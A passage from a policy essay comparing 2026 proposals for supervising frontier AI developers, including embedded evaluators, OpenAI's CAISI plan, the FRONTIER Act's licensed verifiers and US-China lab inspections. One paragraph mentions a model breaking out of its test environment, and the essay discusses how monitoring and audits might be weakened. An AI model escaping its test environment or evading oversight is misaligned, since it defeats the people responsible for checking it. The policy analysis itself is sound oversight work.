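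Zvi Mowshowitz supports the outline but doubts that it would bind an unwilling company. A developer could write a risk report that satisfies the law and reveals little. Anthropic already has one framework for California's law and another as its own policy. Mowshowitz also thinks trade secrets partly explain why evaluators have had less access than companies promised. A legal right to the underlying records would help with both problems, because evaluators could compare the report with what staff wrote and did.

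Leicht proposes something similar that would not need a law at first. The White House would tell developers that it expects them to admit outside evaluators permanently and to let them investigate incidents. The evaluators would have no powers of their own but would have a contact in government who could intervene. Leicht expects companies to comply, since they would not want to fight the administration while preparing to sell shares.

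Leicht prefers private evaluators to government officials for several reasons. The government lacks the expertise, and departments are fighting over who controls AI policy, so any team that one of them builds may end up on the losing side. Safety researchers already talk to evaluators but might stop if someone from the NSA joined the conversation. Leicht also thinks that putting officials into the daily work of private companies would give the state too much power.

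Those are good reasons to use people whom staff will talk to, but the arrangement would give a lot of power to whoever makes the phone call. An administration could send evaluators into a company it disliked but not into one it liked. Leicht calls the reliance on informal pressure objectionable and would prefer a law, but doubts that Congress will pass one in time.

Evaluators who get on well with staff are also more exposed to capture. Leicht replies that the danger is greatest now, while companies choose whether to let evaluators in. The Hugging Face investigators admitted that they worried about discouraging future invitations, which supports this. A government mandate would remove that worry, but it would not stop evaluators from coming to share the staff's outlook. The remedies from banking would still be necessary, as would some officials competent to oversee the evaluators.

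### A compulsory test that cannot block a release

OpenAI published a plan for a federal law on June 2, 2026. CAISI would evaluate the most capable models before their public release, once it had enough expertise and staff. It could recommend safeguards but not forbid a release. The developer would publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed a legal deadline for any reason, including a lack of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty.

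Suppose the deadline is 30 days and CAISI has enough staff to evaluate two models at a time. If four companies submit models in the same week, two can go on sale without a government test. Khan points out that the requirement is therefore weakest when CAISI is busiest. A short extension would be a better default and would still prevent officials from delaying a model indefinitely.

OpenAI opposes giving CAISI a veto because it believes no single institution should be the gatekeeper for new models. Khan accepts that this concern is legitimate and thinks publicity and the threat of lawsuits may be enough for most risks. But they are a poor defence against a catastrophe, because a court cannot undo the release of an engineered virus.

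The plan is stronger on oversight inside companies. Private assessors certified by CAISI would periodically examine powerful internal models, security and monitoring, and report their findings to CAISI. The plan would also keep developers liable for severe harm, but it does not define "severe" or specify the standard of care companies must meet.

OpenAI wants this federal law to replace the state laws on the same risks. Khan's main worry is that the state laws could end before the federal system is ready. Congress could cancel them in a day, but CAISI would need years to develop its tests and certify assessors, and developers would face neither set of rules in the meantime. Congress could avoid this by keeping each state requirement in force until its federal replacement is working.

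### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed bill in Congress is the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. It would require the largest developers to hire a government-licensed "independent verification organisation". The requirement would apply to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

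Verifiers could demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and their work would cover models the company uses only internally. At least every six months, they would send a report simultaneously to the company and the Commerce Department. This would be a large improvement on the embedded programmes of late 2026, because the company could not edit the report before an official read it.

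The bill also includes a penalty meant to discourage leniency. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. Verifiers would therefore have a reason to put every doubt in writing, even though the developer pays them. Some might list so many minor doubts that officials would overlook the serious ones.

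The proposed standard is less convincing. Under it, protection is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model will probably bring $20 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion in damage. The expected damage is only $100 million, so the model passes easily. Nuclear regulators, by contrast, do not allow a plant a higher chance of a meltdown just because it sells more electricity.

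A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90, and the secretary could renew it only after a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order. No federal official could use another law to restrict a model on these grounds.

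The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable chance of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers would have to report much smaller events. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, interprets "reportable incident" to include any model breaking out of its test environment, even if nobody is harmed. Under that interpretation, OpenAI would have had 72 hours to report the Hugging Face attack, but the secretary could not have suspended the model unless the attack pointed to a catastrophic risk.

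Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes licensed verifiers, supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses earlier. This seems right, because an official who knows that a company's monitoring does not work should be able to order the company to fix it without having to predict 50 deaths.

All of these proposals would let the developer make the first decision to train or release a model, but they differ in who would do the checking and who could overrule the developer.

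| Proposal | Who checks | Who could stop a model | On what grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wills | Government supervisors | The supervisor | Serious risk, in the supervisor's judgement |
| ARI | Government examiners, perhaps with private verifiers later | A senior official, then a court | Present or imminent severe harm |
| Brundage and colleagues | Private auditors | Nobody, unless another law allows it | None |
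| Amodei | Government or licensed testers, and embedded evaluators | The government | Unacceptable risk, or abilities that outrun safeguards |
| Leicht | Embedded private evaluators | The White House, by informal pressure | Its own judgement |
| OpenAI | CAISI and certified private assessors | Nobody | None |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private verifiers | The Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk |

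The FRONTIER Act has not come to a vote. In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by the start of December, Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte. The new version would override only weaker state laws and would add audits of how companies use AI to build better AI.

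Any bill not passed by early January will lapse when the current Congress ends. Democrats will control both chambers of the next one, but Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, expects President Trump's veto to be the main obstacle. Overriding it would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. Even if every Democrat voted to override, 11 Republican senators and about 30 Republican representatives would have to join them.

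### American and Chinese inspectors in each other's companies

A national supervisor cannot reassure Americans about what Chinese companies are doing, or Chinese people about American companies. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes "Whole-Lab Inspection", in which the United States and China would send inspectors into each other's frontier developers to verify an agreement to slow AI development.

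The inspectors could enter offices and data centres and question employees. They could also read, but not change, internal messages, work logs, code and records of computing use. AI tools would search this material for signs of forbidden work. Inspectors might, for example, check whether any of the jobs using the most computing power were training a more capable model. Each government would decide how to respond to a violation.

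The proposal relies on people and existing company records because engineers have not yet built devices that could withstand tampering by a hostile state and confirm what a data centre is doing without revealing secrets. The two governments would look for hidden projects by comparing chip makers' sales records with the chips that inspectors had seen, and would check the results against satellite images and electricity data.

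One objection is that inspection would amount to legalized spying. AI Frontiers replies that the secrets already leak. Employees change jobs and discuss breakthroughs on company chat, and a determined state can bribe insiders or hack its way in, so a country might lose its secrets even if it refused inspection.

This reply is only partly convincing. A spy who steals some files learns much less than an inspector who can search all of them, and an inspector who reads about security weaknesses could help others steal the model itself. AI Frontiers compares its plan to the inspections in which Americans and Russians counted each other's warheads, but those inspectors could count warheads without learning how to build one. An AI inspector might have to read the code to know whether a training run broke the agreement.

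The United States and China could first try a narrower version, in which inspectors see records of computing use and ask for more only when something looks wrong. They are far from doing even that. Amodei mentions that the White House has agreed with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Congress is considering stricter limits on chip sales to China.

### Security and a growing list of duties

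Even well-meaning inspectors create a security risk, because anyone who can read a developer's secrets becomes a target for thieves. For the yearly compliance audit, the FRONTIER Act addresses this risk by letting a company require auditors to work on its premises, forbid copies and restrict note-taking. Limits on notes could go too far, because an auditor without a record of the evidence cannot easily defend a finding that the company disputes.

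Wills also worries that a supervisor's duties would expand until it neglected the most serious dangers. The proposals vary widely in scope. OpenAI's proposed law would cover only catastrophic risks, while Brundage and colleagues would have auditors also examine emotional addiction to AI and self-harm. ARI would let the regulator add new kinds of risk but never remove the original ones.

Harms such as addiction deserve attention, but they require different specialists and much larger studies of users. A supervisor with 35 top experts could not do both jobs well. Other agencies could handle those harms, and Congress could require a vote before the supervisor took on anything new. ARI's plan would also force a review by ending the system after nine years unless Congress renews it.

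### Whether the developers' proposals serve the developers

Two of the main plans come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which would be subject to them. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, has accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture since at least 2025. In August 2026 he attacked the idea of a body that would test models before release. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicted "pure regulatory capture", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). He also said China would win the race while American models waited.

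The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that only rich, established companies could afford to comply with such rules. It also notes that METR has received money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president.

The tie is real, and a law should not let Anthropic decide which evaluators are independent. The FRONTIER Act would give that decision to the Commerce Department and require verifiers to disclose where their money comes from.

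The argument about cost is weaker. Anthropic's June plan would cover only companies that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research. If a supervisor cost each developer $11 million, that would be about 1% of a $1 billion research budget. Start-ups would pay nothing until they reached one of those thresholds, although Khan notes that they would then face all the requirements at once. A long queue for tests would do more damage than the fee, which is a good reason to set a deadline with a limited extension.

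A compulsory wait before using new models in research would slow Anthropic too. But if every company had to wait equally long, their ranking would stay much the same, which would benefit whichever company is ahead.

OpenAI's plan would give the government no veto and would replace the state laws the company now has to follow. Amodei's outline would constrain Anthropic more, because it gives the government a veto, lets states pass stricter laws and keeps companies liable even when they comply. *Anthropic's AI Bill* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic showed lawmakers a draft bill that limited government action to imminent, catastrophic risks. If the report is accurate, the company privately asked for less oversight than its chief executive publicly proposed six weeks later. Lawmakers should judge Anthropic by the bills it supports, although Amodei may have changed his mind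 since October.

Other critics think Amodei is too timid. Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Criticism from both directions is hard to reconcile with the idea that everyone who wants strict rules is working for Anthropic, though it does not prove that Amodei has found the right balance.

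Developers could gain more influence by shaping the tests than by shaping the statute. OpenAI proposes that CAISI develop its methods with the companies and rely on measurements they supply. Khan warns that whoever defines the measure of a dangerous ability in effect decides which models are dangerous. Regulators need the companies' knowledge, but they can publish each method, have independent researchers check it and write the final version themselves.
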